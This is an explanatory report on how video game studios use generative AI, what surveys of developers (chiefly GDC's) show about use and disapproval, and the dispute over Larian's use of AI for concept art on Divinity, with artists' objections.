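# Generative AI in video game development: jobs, creative objections and influence on other media

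## How games are made and where generative AI is used

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images, sound or video on request. Video game studios now use it at every step of development, from the first idea to updates after release. It has caused disputes over jobs, actors' voices, artistic credit and what buyers should know about a game. The law firm DLA Piper argued in *Games Saw it Coming* (2025) that anxieties over game art, automated scripts and synthetic voices had since spread from games to other creative industries, software and customer service.

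### What counts as generative AI

For decades, game developers have mostly used "AI" to mean scripted AI rather than generative AI. The ghosts in *Pac-Man* chase the player according to instructions that a programmer wrote. A character in the role-playing game *Baldur's Gate 3* can seem to hold a conversation, but people wrote every line beforehand and the software only picks which one to play.

Procedural generation is another old technique. Developers write rules that a computer combines with random numbers to make content. *Minecraft*'s landscapes are made this way, and so are the more than 18 quintillion planets in the space game *No Man's Sky*, which no workforce could have made by hand. Players have rarely objected, and DLA Piper says this is because they see the technique as extending the designers' work. The content also comes from the studio's own rules, whereas a generative model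 is trained on enormous collections of text, pictures and recordings, most of them other people's work. Nobody can trace a generated painting of a mountain to a particular rule, as a programmer can with a mountain in *Minecraft*.

In conversation, people still use "AI" to mean all of this and more. Adam Boyes, whose consultancy Vivrato interviewed 101 studio leaders in 2026, pointed out that studios also use machine learning to predict which players will quit, and rule-based automation for testing. VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) describes those interviews, so its 94% figure isn't for generative AI alone.

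### Who makes games, and why a big one costs so much

The largest studios, known as AAA studios, employ hundreds or thousands of people on large-budget games. Publishers pay for development, market the game and often own the studio. Independent studios, or indies, are small teams, sometimes one person, and some have no publisher. People buy most games through online shops called storefronts, such as Steam, which the American company Valve runs.

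Outsourcing firms, which are less visible, make whole games or parts of them for other companies, and often follow the client's rules on AI. Sumo Digital, a British outsourcing firm, said that nearly all of its coding teams had adopted AI, but that it uses generative tools only with its partners' permission (Kerr, 2026, *Sumo Digital is using Claude and other generative AI tools*).

Blockbuster games take five to seven years to make and cost $200 million or more, according to NYU Tandon's *Zero-Cost Iteration*, a university article promoting a startup. Most of the money goes to staff. Over six years, $200 million would pay for roughly 250 developers if each cost the studio $130,000 a year in pay and overheads.

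Creating a single monster takes many specialists. A designer decides how it fights. A concept artist draws it, a modeller sculpts it in 3D, a texture artist paints its skin, and a rigger builds the skeleton that lets an animator move it. A programmer writes the code for its behaviour, and a sound designer creates its roar. Testers then look for bugs, such as a doorway it gets stuck in. If the monster is no fun to fight, much of this work is thrown away. A large game has hundreds of elements like this, and each handover between departments takes time.

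A long run of layoffs in the games industry began in 2023, before most studios used generative AI. In the 2024 survey by the Game Developers Conference (GDC), the industry's main professional gathering, only 16% of visual artists and 21% of game designers used the tools, according to *GDC 2026 generative AI game development data*, a summary by the software vendor Ziva. Generative AI is therefore a poor explanation for how the layoffs began, though it may have contributed to later ones.

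### From the pitch to the live game

Few studios use generative AI deeply at every stage. For *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (2026), Zimran Ahmed of the Wharton School interviewed 20 people at studios of all sizes and reported that only three of the studios had AI workflows across a whole team. All three had built themselves around AI from the start. At the others, individual employees usually pasted text into a chat window and copied the answer out.

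A game begins as an idea that a creative director or a few designers must sell to management or a publisher. Producers work out the schedule and budget. Teams use chatbots to draft the pitch document and look for gaps in the design, and image generators to show what the game might look like. At one mid-size studio, staff generated about 16 art styles for the marketing team to test on potential players, and the studio is now developing the one that did best. Ahmed notes that the same test would once have meant commissioning several concept artists. People still have to agree on what they are making, and Ahmed's interviewees said that a team won't commit to a plan it had no hand in. In *Rod Humble and Luke Dicken size up AI's real impact*, Feld (2026) reported that Dicken, who used to run AI at the publisher Take-Two, thinks AI makes it easier to be less bad, while originality "remains a very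 human thing".

Concept artists then settle how the game will look, under an art director who keeps the drawings consistent. An image generator can produce many polished pictures, and a studio can tune one to its own style. Bain's *How will generative AI change the video game industry* gives the example of Blizzard, the maker of *World of Warcraft*, which trained a generator on its own games. In Ahmed's interviews, a technology chief described a concept artist who had been reluctant to use AI and now "cannot work without it". She makes one weapon herself, has the AI generate ten variations and chooses the nine best.

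The next stage is the prototype, a rough playable version that designers and programmers build to find out whether the idea is fun. AI has made this stage very quick. Dean (2026) reports in *This game was made with AI in 30 minutes* that Yuji Horii, the creator of the *Dragon Quest* series, made a small game with AI in that time, though Dean also wondered whether it was good. Someone still has to play the prototype and decide whether to continue. A harder test for AI is the vertical slice, a short section of the game at near-finished quality that studios use to win funding. An executive at a young indie studio told Ahmed that four weeks of work on its slice would look like four months' worth, but this was the company's own estimate, made before the slice was finished.

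Full production takes most of a game's development time and staff. AI makes simple 2D images easy to produce. One developer on the game platform Roblox got 30 icons in a day, where a contractor would have needed weeks. Finished art for a large game has been much harder. *Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies and found no case in which output could go into a game without human revision. People picked the best of many attempts and then corrected it. Unedited 3D models were rarely usable, though few of the studies looked at them, and some art teams reported that image generators had not made background art any faster.

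Those ten studies describe tools that are now at least a year old, and some companies have since gone much further. Epic Games makes *Fortnite* and Unreal Engine, the software that many other studios use to build their games. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported on internal memos about a Disney game that Epic is developing (relayed in Raisbeck, 2026, *Epic Games delays Disney project and pivots to "AI-first" game development*). The directors wrote that the game's art would be "generated with full AI workflows", with humans guiding the tools. The game isn't out, so outsiders can't judge the results yet.

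Epic is also building AI into the next version of its engine. Marcus Wassmer, who leads the engine's development, explains in *The road to Unreal Engine 6* that language models will be able to operate the engine through a standard connection, the Model Context Protocol. An artist could then ask for changes to a scene instead of pasting text between programs. Wassmer wants this to cut the manual work of setting up levels, character skeletons and lighting. Language models are still weak at thinking about space, as Wccftech's *Epic Games Integrates Claude and Gemini into Unreal Engine 6* points out, and Epic has tried to compensate for that.

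Programmers write the rules of play, the tools their colleagues use and the servers behind online games. AI use has gone furthest in programming. The Epic memos include the instruction "no more hand-written code". Rod Humble, who runs the studio Megastructure and has made games since 1990, has AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) write features, and tells developers not to touch the code. Humble spent six months building the software that coordinates the agents, with agents coding full time, and advises others not to try it. A solo developer told Ahmed, "If you can't articulate the logic, the AI can't write the code." The programmer's job moves towards specifying what the code should do and judging whether it does.

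Writers and narrative designers write a game's story and thousands of incidental lines for passers-by, known as barks. The French publisher Ubisoft built Ghostwriter, a tool that drafts barks for its writers to choose from and edit. When Ubisoft presented it at the Game Developers Conference, some developers responded that editing machine drafts could waste time, and others that junior writers would lose a way into the job. The law firm DLA Piper considers the tool a sensible way to speed up a tedious task.

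Composers, sound designers, voice actors and voice directors produce a game's audio. Text-to-speech programs such as ElevenLabs read lines aloud with a chosen accent and emotion, and other tools compose music that adapts to the action. A team can use a synthetic voice to try out a scene, then hire an actor once the lines are final. Some studios keep the synthetic voice in the finished game, but an audio director in New York quoted by Ziva says that none of the generative AI used at their studio "survives to a stage where players experience it".

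Quality assurance (QA) testers play the game repeatedly to find faults. Wassmer reports that Epic uses models to write automated tests and trace the causes of crashes, and Humble uses a swarm of agents for QA. An agent can find a doorway where a monster gets stuck, but someone who plays games for pleasure needs to judge whether a fight is exciting, and teams can neglect to check this. At the event where Humble and Dicken spoke, the consultant Tadhg Kelly described a team whose agents did so much of the playtesting that nobody on it had looked at the game.

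Translators and their editors adapt a game's text for other countries. Language models can now translate a whole script cheaply, and 45% of developers in a 2025 survey for Google Cloud, which sells AI services, used AI for translation, according to Dataconomy's *87 percent of game devs already use AI tools survey finds* (2025). But lines are hard to translate correctly without seeing the game. "Open" on a screen may be a command or a description of a door, and many languages need a different word for each. A human translator who can see the screen can tell which is meant.

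The publisher's marketing staff make trailers and advertisements for the release and write the game's page on each storefront. BCG's *Could GenAI be gaming's ultimate power up* found companies already testing AI for store descriptions and advertising copy. Staff still decide what the company publishes, and they have reason to check it closely because AI-generated promotional images have drawn complaints from artists and online communities.

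Many games keep changing for years after release. Live operations teams, made up of designers, artists, server engineers and community managers, fix bugs and add things to do or buy. Ahmed describes an indie studio where a player reports a bug in a chat channel, a program files it, and an AI coding tool proposes a fix within minutes for a developer to review. Using AI to make new characters and costumes is more contentious. In June 2026 Poncle, the maker of *Vampire Survivors*, said it was "reviewing" a planned crossover with *Fortnite* because Epic uses generative AI for game assets, according to Engadget's *Epic Games details how it's embracing generative AI in Unreal Engine*.

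### Three kinds of use

Whether a use of AI causes trouble depends a good deal on what reaches the player. Some uses leave no trace in the game, such as meeting notes, brainstorming, the 16 test styles, or a temporary voice that an actor later replaces. Players can learn of these only if someone at the studio tells them. Any objection to them is about how the studio works, for instance whether it has stopped hiring concept artists.

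Other uses leave AI-generated material in the finished game, such as icons, translated text, synthetic voices or code written by an agent. The studio finalizes this material before release, so someone has had the chance to check it. Most of the arguments are about pictures and voices, which players can see or hear. DLA Piper notes that AI help for programmers has caused far less public alarm.

Developers can easily move from one of these uses to another by accident. For example, a generated placeholder texture will stay in the finished game if nobody remembers to replace it. Concept art is harder to classify, because a generated sketch of a castle can influence the castle in the game even though an artist builds all of the final version.

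Real-time generation happens while the player is playing, such as when a character improvises answers to whatever the player types. The studio can't review those answers in advance, and players have goaded AI characters into saying offensive things. Valve therefore asks developers on Steam to disclose live-generated content separately from pre-generated content and requires extra safeguards for it, as Ternar and colleagues explain. Real-time generation is still uncommon. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) cites an analysis of Steam disclosures in which the most common uses were voices, visual assets, translation and help with development. In GDC's 2026 survey, summarised in Wccftech's *AI is theft I have to use it otherwise I'll get fired*, research and brainstorming came first, with asset generation at 19% and features that players use directly at 5%.

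## How many developers use generative AI and what they think of it

About 40% of people who work in games use generative AI in their jobs, and a little over half think it is bad for the industry. Both numbers come from the State of the Game Industry survey, which GDC runs with the research firm Omdia. GDC has published answers to both questions in four editions since 2024. The trend is less certain than it appears in headlines, partly because GDC redesigned the survey halfway through that period.

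### Four editions of the GDC survey

GDC's *2024 State of the Game Industry* (2024) listed ethical concerns about generative AI among the industry's troubles, alongside layoffs, studio takeovers and orders to return to the office. More than half of respondents called generative AI's effect on the industry mixed, and positive answers slightly outnumbered negative ones. Two years later, in GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), 52% of more than 2,300 respondents called the effect negative and 7% called it positive. That edition came out in January, but GDC then moved publication to the end of the year and released a second 2026 edition in November. *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026) reports that the November edition drew on more than 2,600 people in 69 countries.

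| Edition | Use it at work | Negative effect | Mixed effect | Positive effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 31% | 18% | 57% | 21% | 4% |
| 2025 | 36% | 30% | 51% | 13% | 6% |
| January 2026 | 36% | 52% | 30% | 7% | 11% |
| November 2026 | 40% | 55% | 35% | 8% | 2% |

The 31% for 2024 comes from Ziva. The remainder is whatever is left of 100%, presumably people who were unsure.

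Press reports disagree about the negative share in November. Haddick (2026), in *Over A Third Of Game Developers Have Lost A Job*, gave 56%. But GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*, which quotes GDC's report at length, has 55% negative, 35% mixed and 8% positive. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026) has the same three numbers, so 55% is almost certainly right. (Leave out the 2% remainder and 55% does become 56%, which may be how the other number arose.)

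The apparent rise in negative views from 52% in January to 55% in November may not be real. The share of respondents who chose none of the three answers fell from 11% to 2% over the same period. People rarely make up their minds that quickly, so GDC may well have changed how it offered or counted a "don't know" answer. Among respondents who chose one of the three answers, 58% were negative in January and 56% in November. Opinion turned sharply against generative AI up to the end of 2025, when people filled in the January survey, and has hardly moved since.

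### What people use it for

GDC's task percentages cover only the 40% of respondents who use generative AI. In November, according to GamesRadar+, 73% of these users did research or brainstorming with it, 62% analysed data or summarised documents, 56% wrote or debugged code and 42% proofread. Those who used it for code were therefore about 22% of all respondents, and the 57% of users who told GDC they use it every day were about 23%.

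Few developers use generative AI to make images. IT之家 reported that 22% of users produce concept art or visual ideas with it. GamesRadar+ reported that 11% of users make promotional images and video, and 8% make production art or final game assets. The 8% amounts to about 3% of respondents, or some 80 people out of 2,600. It is lower than January's 19% for "asset generation", but this probably doesn't mean that use collapsed within a year, because the January label could have covered rough sketches and placeholders, which November's "final game assets" excluded.

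The list of tools in the January survey also dated quickly. Claude Code, a coding agent, was missing from it, and several respondents wrote it in. ChatGPT led with 74% of users, ahead of Google Gemini at 37% and Microsoft Copilot at 22%. Midjourney, the most popular image generator, had 17%.

### Who uses it

The overall figure combines game studios, where GDC found in January that 30% of people used generative AI, with publishers, support companies and marketing firms, where 58% did. Use also rose with seniority, from 29% of people below studio director to 36% of studio directors and 47% of upper management.

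Older workers use generative AI more than younger ones, by 46% to 34% in January. By November, 54% of respondents over 45 used it, eight points more than a year earlier, according to *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* (林, 2026). Differences in jobs probably explain part of the age gap, since GDC's older respondents more often hold business roles. Men also use it more than women, by 45% to 33% in November.

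GDC put similar questions to about 50 students in the January edition, and 39% of them used generative AI in their studies. A game design student in Illinois said the point of school was to learn to make games, and AI would get in the way. Of the students, 57% thought its effect on the industry was negative, but with so few people the margin of error is about 14 points either way. Of roughly 100 educators, 58% used the tools and 53% called the effect mixed.

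Use of generative AI varies more by kind of game than by age or sex. In November, 70% of respondents at studios that make only mobile games used it, as did 58% of those working on free-to-play games, which cost nothing to start and earn money from purchases or advertising. Haddick reported that fewer than a third of indie developers, and of people making paid games, used it. The difference may arise because free-to-play games need a steady supply of advertisements, events and small images, but GDC's figures aren't enough to confirm this.

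Employers' policies on AI vary just as widely. In the January survey, 28% of respondents said their company made the tools optional, and 22% said it allowed only selected ones. Another 16% worked under a complete ban, 6% could use only in-house tools, and 6% had to use AI. The rest had no company policy or didn't know of one. By November, 23% reported a ban and another 11% said their employer discouraged use, according to Haddick. Bans seem to have spread, although GDC apparently reworded the question between the surveys, since the "discouraged" answer is new.

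Pressure to use generative AI is strongest at the largest companies. 林 reported that 27% of respondents at AAA studios felt encouraged or pressured to use it, compared with 9% at indies. Unfortunately, GDC put "encouraged" and "pressured" together, although a free software licence and a threat to someone's job are very different. Some people clearly feel threatened. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote in the January survey, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." A senior artist in Germany, whose employer bans the tools without telling staff why, wrote, "I'm with my employer on this."

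### Whether the rise from 36% to 40% is real

Two random samples from an unchanged industry would differ slightly by chance. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a share *p* among *n* people. It is 1.0 percentage points for 36% of 2,300 people and 0.96 for 40% of 2,600. The standard error of the difference is √(1.0² + 0.96²), or about 1.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 2.7 points.

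The observed rise of 4 points exceeds sampling error. It would still do so, barely, if rounding hid a smaller gap of 3 points, such as 36.5% to 39.5%. If GDC put the question only to people with jobs, each sample would shrink to about 2,000 and the margin on the difference would grow to 3 points, still less than the observed rise. The rise would fall within sampling error only if the ±3 points that GDC gives for its January survey applied to both editions. That margin is wider than the formula requires, and it would make the margin on the difference 4.2 points.

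All this assumes a random sample, but GDC's respondents chose to take part, and more than half of the January respondents had attended the conference at least once in the past ten years. People who are angry about AI have more reason to answer a survey that asks about it. If only 45% of the industry thought AI's effect was negative, but those people were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to respond, the survey would show 55%. Formulas for sampling error don't account for this bias, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce it.

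Some developers who use AI may also have kept quiet about it in surveys. A game designer in California did disclose it in GDC's January survey, but wrote, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash."

Self-selection is a weaker explanation for the change in opinion since 2024. If the true share of critics had stayed at 18%, they would have had to go from being as likely as other developers to respond to being nearly five times as likely for the survey to report 52%. Critics may have become more likely to respond, but probably not by enough to explain the whole shift.

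The US share of respondents also rose between the two 2026 editions, from 54% to about 63%, although GDC had wanted more answers from other countries. Its project lead, Beth Elderkin, told Takahashi this was because people in Asia see these questions differently from people in North America and Europe. According to GamesRadar+, 44% of respondents outside the US used generative AI, so use inside the US must have been about 38% for the total to be 40%. With January's mix of countries, the total would have been 41%, so the larger US share didn't cause the rise in generative AI use and may have hidden a little of it.

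Unemployment is harder to correct for. 林 (2026) reported in *遊戲開發者大會報告：三分之一從業人員遭裁 AI 應用衝擊勞動市場* that it rose from 13% of respondents to 21%. GDC asked in January whether people used the tools "as part of your job". If everyone without a job answered no in both editions, the share of people in work who used the tools rose from 41% to 51%. If GDC left them out of the question, it rose from 36% to 40%. The true change could be larger than the published one, but the published totals don't show by how much.

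GDC redesigned its survey for the January 2026 edition. It hired an outside consultant, moved to a new survey platform and gave people different questions depending on their job, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs*. It also tried to reach more marketers, investors and support staff. GDC warned readers against comparisons with earlier years and said that reliable ones would have to wait until 2027. It presumably meant the edition that the new schedule brought forward to November 2026. The comparison between the two 2026 editions is therefore the most reliable in the series, and the comparison between 2025 and January 2026 is the least reliable.

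The largest shift in opinion, from 30% negative to 52%, coincided with the survey's redesign. Its wider reach should have made the results less negative, because business people like generative AI more than developers do. In the January survey, 19% of executives thought the technology's effect was positive, compared with 7% of all respondents. The shift was therefore probably real, but its size is doubtful.

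Elderkin told GamesBeat that January's 36% usage figure matched the previous year's. But the January survey included more business people, who use the tools far more than developers do, so the total should have risen. If it stayed flat, use among the people who make games may have fallen during 2025.

### Surveys that give other numbers

One other survey did find a fall. The Game Developer Collective, also working with Omdia, found that 24% of developers used generative AI in late 2024, 36% in early 2025 and 29% in early 2026, according to Outlook Respawn's *AI in video games*. The 29% is close to the 30% that GDC found at game studios in its January edition. The seven-point drop could be chance if each round had fewer than about 350 respondents. If it wasn't, some developers who tried the tools in 2025 gave them up, and use then grew again during 2026. Better coding agents could explain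 the recovery, since code is one of the uses that gained ground in GDC's November figures, but this is a guess that another round of the Collective's survey would test.

The 2025 survey for Google Cloud found a much higher figure, with 87% of developers using AI tools. Its figure for translation alone, 45%, is higher than GDC's for all uses of generative AI. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, so the two surveys must have reached different people or used different definitions of "AI". Google also had an interest in a high number, so GDC's figure is the safer guide to generative AI use in the US and Europe. The maker of the Unity engine also has products to sell, but its *2026 Unity Game Development Report* (Axler, 2026) described studios as taking "a prudent approach to AI tools".

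GDC's survey represents East Asian developers poorly. Only 1% of its January respondents lived in Japan and 1% in China, roughly two dozen volunteers each, though both countries have very large games industries.

The 94% from Vivrato's interviews is a share of studios rather than people, so a studio counts as a user even if only one employee pastes text into a chatbot. VGC reported that more than half of the leaders interviewed said AI wasn't deeply embedded in production. When GDC asked respondents in January whether their company or department used generative AI, 52% said yes and 13% weren't sure. The leaders who agreed to Vivrato's interviews may run studios that are keener on AI, but managers also know about software that some of their employees have never seen.

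GDC's numbers also suggest some unofficial use. Among people who didn't use generative AI themselves, 35% said that their company did. The overall figure was 52%, which implies that only about 82% of users said the same. So nearly one user in five either thought their company didn't use the tools or wasn't sure. This fits Ahmed's Wharton interviews, in which most of the use came from individual employees. Twenty interviews can't establish how common this is, but they show how a company can have many users and no AI in its production process.

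### Why managers use it more than artists

Apart from coding, people in the games industry use generative AI mostly for research, summaries, proofreading and email. Those tasks take up much of a manager's day but very little of an artist's. A manager can also fix a clumsy summary in a minute, while an artist who generates a sword has to make it match the game's other objects and work for the animator.

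The risks also differ by role. Players see an artist's work but not an executive's emails or budget spreadsheets, so their complaints are about the art. In the Game Developer Collective's survey, 47% of developers expected generative AI to harm the quality of games and 11% expected it to help. The artists credited for the work have the most to lose if the 47% are right.

Artists also have objections that managers mostly don't share. The main complaints in the January survey's written answers were about where the training data came from, how much energy the tools use and whether they will replace people. Artists have more reason to object than their employers do, because image generators compete with the artists whose pictures they were trained on. In the survey, 64% of respondents in visual and technical arts thought generative AI's effect on the industry was negative, as did 63% of game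 designers and writers.

Programmers have the most capable generative tools of any craft in the industry, yet 59% of them were also negative about generative AI. Testers and community support staff were the most negative in November, at 76%, according to IT之家. These groups were small in the sample, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### How use and disapproval can rise together

Between 2024 and November 2026, the share of respondents using generative AI rose from 31% to 40%, while the share calling its effect negative tripled to 55%. These totals don't show whether any users hold that negative view, because the 60% of respondents who didn't use the tools in November could include all of the critics.

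Only 8% of respondents in November thought the effect was positive. Even if all of them used the tools, the other 32% of respondents who use them must have called the effect negative or mixed, or given no view. That is at least four in five users. The same calculation for 2024, when 31% used the tools and 21% thought the effect was positive, gives a minimum of about one in three. Enthusiasm can therefore no longer be common among users, however opinion changed among non-users.

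One reason is that GDC asks separately whether developers use the tools in their jobs and whether the tools are good for the industry. Someone can find a chatbot useful for meeting notes and still think it will eliminate colleagues' jobs or fill Steam with bad games, both worries 林 found among respondents in November. In the January survey, a marketing manager in Canada admitted to using ChatGPT to test marketing ideas despite being outspokenly against AI.

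Other people use it because they feel they have no choice. GamesRadar+ quotes GDC's finding that a small group of respondents don't want to use generative AI at work but have to. Competition can also push people to use it, even when no employer requires it. A director in Washington state, who had already lost a job to AI, thought it foolish not to learn the tools, since company heads will always look for ways to save money. If everyone reasons this way, use will spread even though most people in the industry don't want it to.

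GDC offered a different explanation in January, that people like generative AI less the more they know about it, but the survey's breakdown points the other way. Business staff use the tools most and are among the least hostile, while game studios use them less and have many of the critics. Approval may lead people to use the tools, or approval and use may both depend on the job. The survey can't show whether experience changes minds because GDC questions a new group of volunteers each time, not the same people in successive years.

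Outright refusal seems to be becoming rarer. In January, about 30% of more than 1,600 written answers opposed using generative AI in any capacity, according to an analysis GDC did with its internal AI tool. In November, one respondent in ten opposed any use, and GDC wrote that people were "forming more nuanced views". The two shares have different bases, so the actual fall may be smaller. Objections to particular uses, however, have hardened. More people than before condemned AI in features that players see or use, and several raised a worry new that year, that relying on the tools would erode their own skills.

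Many developers use generative AI for some parts of their work but not others. A solo developer in Washington state, who is paying for a game out of savings, wrote in the January survey, "I can't compete without using AI to some extent." The developer refuses, however, to put any AI output in the game.

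## Concept art for Larian's Divinity, and developers' creative objections

Larian Studios, the Belgian company that made *Baldur's Gate 3*, let its staff use generative AI in the early stages of its next game, *Divinity*, and promised that players would never see the output. When Larian's founder and head, Swen Vincke, described this policy in December 2025, artists objected so strongly that within a month the studio had stopped using the tools for concept art.

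### What Larian said and what it changed

Larian announced *Divinity*, a role-playing game, at the Game Awards in December 2025. A few days later, on 16 December, Bloomberg published Jason Schreier's interview with Vincke. Schreier wrote that Larian had been "pushing hard on generative AI", although Vincke had seen no big gains in efficiency. Staff used it to explore ideas, fill out presentations, develop concept art and write placeholder text. Vincke said people would write and act everything in the finished game. Some employees had objected to the tools, but he thought everyone was now "more or less OK with the way we're using it".

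A former Larian artist publicly disagreed within hours. In a post quoted in Plunkett (2025), *I Don't Think Larian's CEO Understands How Art Is Made*, the artist described loving the job "until AI" and urged the studio to show its employees some respect.

Vincke responded on X the same day that Larian had 72 artists, 23 of them concept artists, and was hiring more. He denied having said that Larian used AI to develop concept art. He said artists used it to look for references, as they used Google and art books, and as "a rough outline for composition which we replace with original concept art". His reply drew more criticism. The artist RJ Palmer called it spin and argued that anyone who generates ideas with AI is using AI in the game. Xalavier Nelson Jr., head of the indie studio Strange Scaffold, asked why Larian, after two years of crediting the success of *Baldur's Gate 3* to a team it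 had kept together, was now suggesting that major parts of the work didn't matter.

Schreier then released a rough transcript, which GamesRadar+ summarised. In it, Vincke said employees could decide for themselves whether to use AI. Concept artists used generated images "the same way they would use photos", and some scripters probably used ChatGPT for temporary text. Level designers used generated assets in white-boxing, or building a rough level out of basic objects to see how it plays. Vincke also said that Larian had bought a small concept art firm while other companies were cutting such artists because of AI. He doubted that AI had made anything faster, though staff tried more things.

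Schreier's phrase "pushing hard" is an odd description of an optional tool. Vincke's denial about concept art is weaker. If a concept artist paints over a generated composition, the generator has contributed to the concept art, even if none of the generated pixels remain.

Larian's publishing director, Michael Douse, thought the studio was a poor target for so much scorn, according to GamesRadar+'s *Baldur's Gate 3 and Divinity publishing lead*. Vincke also told the games site IGN that Larian wasn't trimming teams to replace people with AI (quoted in Nintendo Wire, 2025). He promised that the developers would answer questions on Reddit in the new year.

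PC Gamer's *Larian swears off gen AI concept art tools* reports that on 9 January 2026 Vincke ruled out any generated art in *Divinity* and said that the studio would "refrain from using gen AI tools during concept art development". According to Windows Central, the writing director, Adam Smith, confirmed that Larian wasn't using AI for written content. Other departments would keep experimenting with generative AI, because Vincke believes that more attempts generally lead to better gameplay. He also did not rule out generated assets in Larian's games, provided that the studio was certain of the training data's origins and its creators' consent. He wrote that any model used for this would be trained on data that Larian owned.

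Vincke said that the earlier explanation had caused confusion and that he wanted to leave no room for doubt, but he didn't say that the critics had been right. Larian also gave up little with the decision, since by his own account the tools hadn't saved time.

### What developers told GamesRadar+

Six months later, *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI* (Wood, 2026) drew on interviews with more than 30 developers, whose credits include *Dragon Age*, *Uncharted* and *Marvel Rivals*. A companion GamesRadar+ article, *It creates lesser games*, focused on 25 indie developers. The two groups seem to come from the same round of interviews, so their numbers shouldn't be added together.

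Most of the indie developers weren't interested in generative AI, although small teams are supposed to gain the most from it because they have the least money and the fewest people. They described it as some mixture of a threat to their reputation, a trap for newcomers, a legal risk they couldn't take and a tool that didn't work well enough. One called it "slightly faster, and a lot worse, but it's also more expensive".

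A journalist's interviewees aren't a random sample, but the result fits GDC's finding that fewer than a third of indies use the tools. It's less clear how many indies object on principle. Osama Dorias, creative director at Heartloop Games, told Wen (2026), in *It might be impossible to develop a game*, that indies worry about falling behind if they ignore AI. He thinks most of them hold back because of the stigma, which he considers deserved. If he's right, some would start using AI as soon as players stopped minding. The objections below would still apply, because they concern the tools' effects on the work and the people who make it.

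### A polished image can settle a design too early

Some concept artists say AI has made their job harder and less fulfilling, which Creative Bloq's *AI was supposed to make artists' work easier* attributes to a misconception about what concept art is for. An early sketch may deliberately show just a castle's outline, leaving the windows, stone and lighting for later, so that the art director responds only to the outline. An AI-generated castle has those details from the start. If the director becomes attached to it, the artist is left to copy it. Psychologists use the term "design fixation" for a related problem, in which people who see an example before they start designing tend to repeat its features, including its faults.

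Generated art can influence a game even after human artists replace it. The detective game *The Roottrees Are Dead* originally used art from the image generator Midjourney. Human artists replaced all of it for the Steam version, but they used the generated pictures as references. Robin Ward, who co-developed the new version, accepts that people who say "no AI means no AI" would still consider it an AI game.

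The best reply is that AI can also delay the decision. Vincke said that experimentation at Larian had become broader, and a team that looks at 16 styles is less likely to settle for the first one it sees. Photographs and film stills are just as polished as generated images, and concept artists have always collected them. The objection is weaker when an artist sketches the castle first and then generates variations, because the artist has already made the main decision. It is much stronger against a generated composition outline, one of the uses Vincke described, because composition is among the first things a concept artist decides.

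### Looking for references is part of the design

Vincke's comparison of generative AI with Google and art books annoyed Plunkett more than anything else in his post. Plunkett argued that artists look at paintings, photographs and the weather because they can relate to the experience in them, whereas a generator gives them other people's work mashed together. He compared using one to asking a phone's autocorrect for relationship advice.

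A more practical version of this argument is that artists doing research can find things they wouldn't have known to put in a prompt. An artist designing a crane for a medieval harbour, for example, might learn from old pictures that many real cranes had a huge wooden wheel, with people walking inside it to lift the load. The artist would then have a better crane, and perhaps an idea for a scene or a puzzle. A generated crane might look splendid but be unable to lift anything, and the artist would have no source to check it against.

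Vincke's comparison has some merit, because image searches also return many other artists' fantasy paintings, with the usual clichés. A generator can show a crane made of living coral, which nobody has photographed, and a chatbot can explain how real cranes worked. Artists can use a generator and still visit the library, but problems start when a deadline leaves time only for the generator.

Plunkett wouldn't accept even careful use of AI in concept art, because he thinks the process of making art is the point of it and no use of AI is excusable. Better references won't persuade anyone who believes that. People who care mainly about the finished game will want to know whether AI makes games worse, but they can't learn that from *Divinity*, since Larian stopped using AI for concept art long before release.

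### Output drifts towards the average

An image generator learns which features usually appear together. No prompt describes everything in a picture, so the model fills the gaps with whatever is typical. Someone who asks only for a fantasy castle will probably get tall towers on a cliff at sunset.

Gibbs, a solo developer in Australia who likes the tools, told Infinite Lives that they let him prototype a new feature in a couple of days instead of a couple of weeks. But he said the result has "a sort of generic aesthetic", according to the article, which Startup Daily also carried. He advises developers to come up with the core ideas themselves and let AI help only with parts of them.

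Before the argument over *Divinity*, Vincke said that studios obsessed with AI wouldn't gain a competitive advantage because everybody would have the same tools, PC Gamer reported.

Defenders can fairly point out that fantasy games were full of towers on cliffs long before 2022. A skilled artist can also push a generator away from the obvious by giving it a sketch, rejecting most of its output or tuning it to the studio's own art as Blizzard did. And players may not care much. The solo developer Optima Arch made *Slotbound* with generative AI tools, and Wen reports that it grossed more than $1 million in its first week on Steam. Those sales show that a game made this way can find a large audience, though they don't measure its originality.

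### Makers lose skill and ownership

In November 2026, six European game unions published a manifesto against generative AI, according to Parker's *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers* (2026). The unions oppose using it for early concept art and reference materials, so they would have objected to Larian's original arrangement too. In IWGB Game Workers' *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry* (2026), the unions argue that AI turns skilled work into supervising a machine and correcting its mistakes, so workers learn less and stop feeling that the result is theirs. They support this partly with a study by Shaw and Nave, in which people using generative AI frequently accepted wrong answers, especially under time pressure. The study's finding is about AI users in general, so it's only indirect evidence about artists.

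In 2024 an artist called Jess had already told the BBC, for its article *How AI is fuelling uncertainty for game developers*, that artists worried about ending up as assistants to the AI. David Gaider, a former *Dragon Age* writer, is more concerned about beginners, and asked "how are we going to train up the next generation of devs" if AI does every entry-level task, PC Gamer reported. Some people enjoy the work itself. Bradley Boothe, who makes the indie game *Queen's Domain*, told GamesRadar+ that "making things is the whole point".

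Wen describes an unnamed indie developer who has a more favorable view of AI and used to work on large teams at AAA studios. The developer used to spend 80% of their time working out how to implement features. AI now writes the code, and the developer spends that time on why a feature belongs in the game. At a big studio, adding a feature meant writing specifications, persuading engineers and producers, and waiting weeks. Now it takes an afternoon. The developer doesn't want fully automated production, but clearly feels more ownership of the game than before.

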